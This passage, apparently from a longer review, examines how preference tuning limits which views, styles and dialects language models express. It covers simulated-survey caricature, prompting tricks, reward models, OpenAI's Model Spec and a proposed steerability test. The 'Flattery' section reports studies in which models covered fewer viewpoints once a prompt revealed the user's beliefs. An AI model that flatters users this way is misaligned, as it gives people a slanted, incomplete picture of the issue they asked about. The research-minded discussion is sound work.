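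However, some gaps may be common to most models. *POW* (2025) used writing tasks to draw out political stances indirectly and found that most models rarely or never expressed positions that combine left-wing economics with authoritarian government, or right-wing economics with personal liberty. *POW* describes this as an "inability or unwillingness" without settling which. If the cause is an unwillingness shared by most companies' models, someone who holds one of these views may gain little by switching models.

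### Flattery

A model that adapts to its users may also tell them what they want to hear. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) split real people's answers to questions into separate claims and measured how many of those claims a model's reply covered. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed.

This is a real danger, but it comes from a model treating an opinion as a request. Suppose a resident writes, "I can't stand the noise. Should they build the airport?" The resident has mentioned an opinion and asked an open question, so the reply should still include the case for building. If the same resident asks for a speech against the airport, the reply should leave that case out. Testers can use both prompts to check whether a model makes this distinction.

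Dierking and colleagues point out that if models were perfectly steerable, many alignment problems would become problems of supplying the right context. To personalise a reply, for example, a developer would only have to identify the user and their relevant preferences. Someone would still have to decide which facts about a user should change the answer, and flattery shows that this decision is difficult.

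### Caricature

A user may ask for a group's view and get a stereotype. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe. Evidence from newer models supports this. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered survey questions as 640 people, using a written description of each. On average, the models' totals differed from the real population's by 23 to 31 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol, at 31, did no better than the much older GPT-4.1 mini, at 30.

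The models also did badly on differences between demographic groups. No model got the direction of the difference right in more than 51 of 110 comparisons. With a separate set of 256 American characters, 97 to 100 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's characters gave the same answer on three of five questions.

Running the models at a temperature of 0 in the main survey may have contributed to this unanimity. At that setting, if every character leans 60 to 40 towards the same option, all of them will choose it. But sampling more widely wouldn't correct a difference in the wrong direction.

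Caricature matters less when the user belongs to the group being described. A conservative farmer who asks for a speech can see that it sounds wrong and say so, but a student who asks what conservative farmers think can't easily tell if the answer is a caricature. Requesting a range of views within the group would help. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* identifies this combination of the Overton form with a specific population as promising and underused.

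The objection exposes a weakness in the argument. A model can write a reply for every labelled group even if members of that group can't prompt it to express their own views. People who hold a view are therefore the best judges of whether a reply represents it faithfully, as in the Overton benchmark.

### Prompts that only some people know

People who know how to ask can still get many outputs that seem lost. This means that a model works better for some people than for others who want the same thing, so tuning can do harm even when the outputs remain available.

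Suppose a plain request for a speech in the user's own dialect works 5 per cent of the time, and pasting in examples raises this to 60 per cent. Within five attempts, 99 per cent of the people who know to paste examples will succeed, compared with 23 per cent of those who don't. If only one user in five knows, about 38 per cent of all users will succeed. A company that tested the model with its own staff, who would probably know to paste examples, might see a rate close to 99 per cent.

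OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". An AI that expresses some views only in response to a prompting trick falls short of that, even if everyone has the same app. Companies can help users who don't know the trick without retraining the model. They could add a button for uploading writing samples, or have the app suggest uploading them after a user rejects two drafts. A menu of ready-made styles also helps, but only if it includes the style a user wants.

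### One signal or one side

Preference tuning puts some legitimate outputs out of reach in some models. One-sided training made requests for the opposing side much less effective, and Spectrum Tuning (Sorensen et al.) found that finished models often followed a person's examples less accurately than their base models did. In some models, however, preference tuning has made opinions named in the prompt easier to get.

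Even where the claim is true, the conclusion depends on what "a single signal" means. The earlier airport calculation showed that a single reward can make opposing essays very rare by default and still nearly certain on request. So a single signal doesn't have to fail anyone, but it does when it leaves out users' requests or gives more weight to the raters' own tastes than to what the user asked for.

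Current reward models may not be precise enough to avoid this. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and compared the averages with scores from six reward models. The scores agreed less with the averages when people rated the replies about equally or disagreed about them. Part of this was inevitable, because any scoring method has little to match when the human averages barely differ. The weaker agreement is still a problem, because tuning can turn a small error in the reward into a large difference in probability.

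Most people, including those whose views a tuned model handles badly, would find a base model much harder to use. A stronger complaint than the loss of the base model is that the developer could have kept those views reachable in the tuned model with few drawbacks. The recognition training described earlier suggests that this may be possible for opinions that a prompt can name, but nobody has shown it for a personal style or a dialect.

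### What OpenAI's rules promise

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values. They include human agency (people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves) and faithfulness to human intent.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those limits. Some outputs are therefore deliberately out of a user's reach, and an app's developer, rather than OpenAI, may have set the limit.

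Earlier documents were more specific about the limits. The version that OpenAI (2025) published the previous October stated that customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT should never override any principle above the "guideline" level. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, said that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, provided the model isn't causing significant harm. Because that promise is about discussion, a calm summary of the case against the airport would satisfy it, but the resident with a speech to give needs the model to argue the case.

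Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version also drops most of the style rules. This may not change much for someone like Barry. Deleting a rule doesn't retrain a model, and a habit can also come from raters' tastes or other models' text. It might help in the longer run if OpenAI's training stops rewarding the house style that the old rules described.

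A new subsection on context could matter more. It explains how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Someone who can't describe their writing style could benefit, since the model would have many examples of it in their messages. But those messages also reveal what the person believes, and models covered fewer views when they had that information.

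*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec and judges them similar in philosophy and practice, so a sudden change in model behaviour seems unlikely. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI uses to check how well its models follow the spec. These tests can catch a broken rule, but a model could lose a style that no rule mentions and still pass.

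### A test that starts with the user's request

Dierking and colleagues note that other researchers have also called for more attention to steerability. The Overton benchmark has much of what a good test would need, including contested questions, groups of people who share a view, and ratings from their members. Its main gap is that participants could not make their own requests.

A steerability version could give each participant five attempts to get the model to state their view in their own style, using any prompt that didn't dictate the text. Other people from the same group would then rate the results without seeing the prompts. Because participants would write their own prompts, an output that only experts could reach would count as a failure for everyone else. Repeating the test on checkpoints from before and after preference tuning would help show whether tuning caused the failures.

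The results should include a success rate for each group as well as the average. Suppose a model succeeds 95 per cent of the time for a view that 90 per cent of people hold, and 10 per cent of the time for a view that the other 10 per cent hold. Its average success rate looks respectable at 86.5 per cent, even though it fails 90 per cent of the time for the smaller group.
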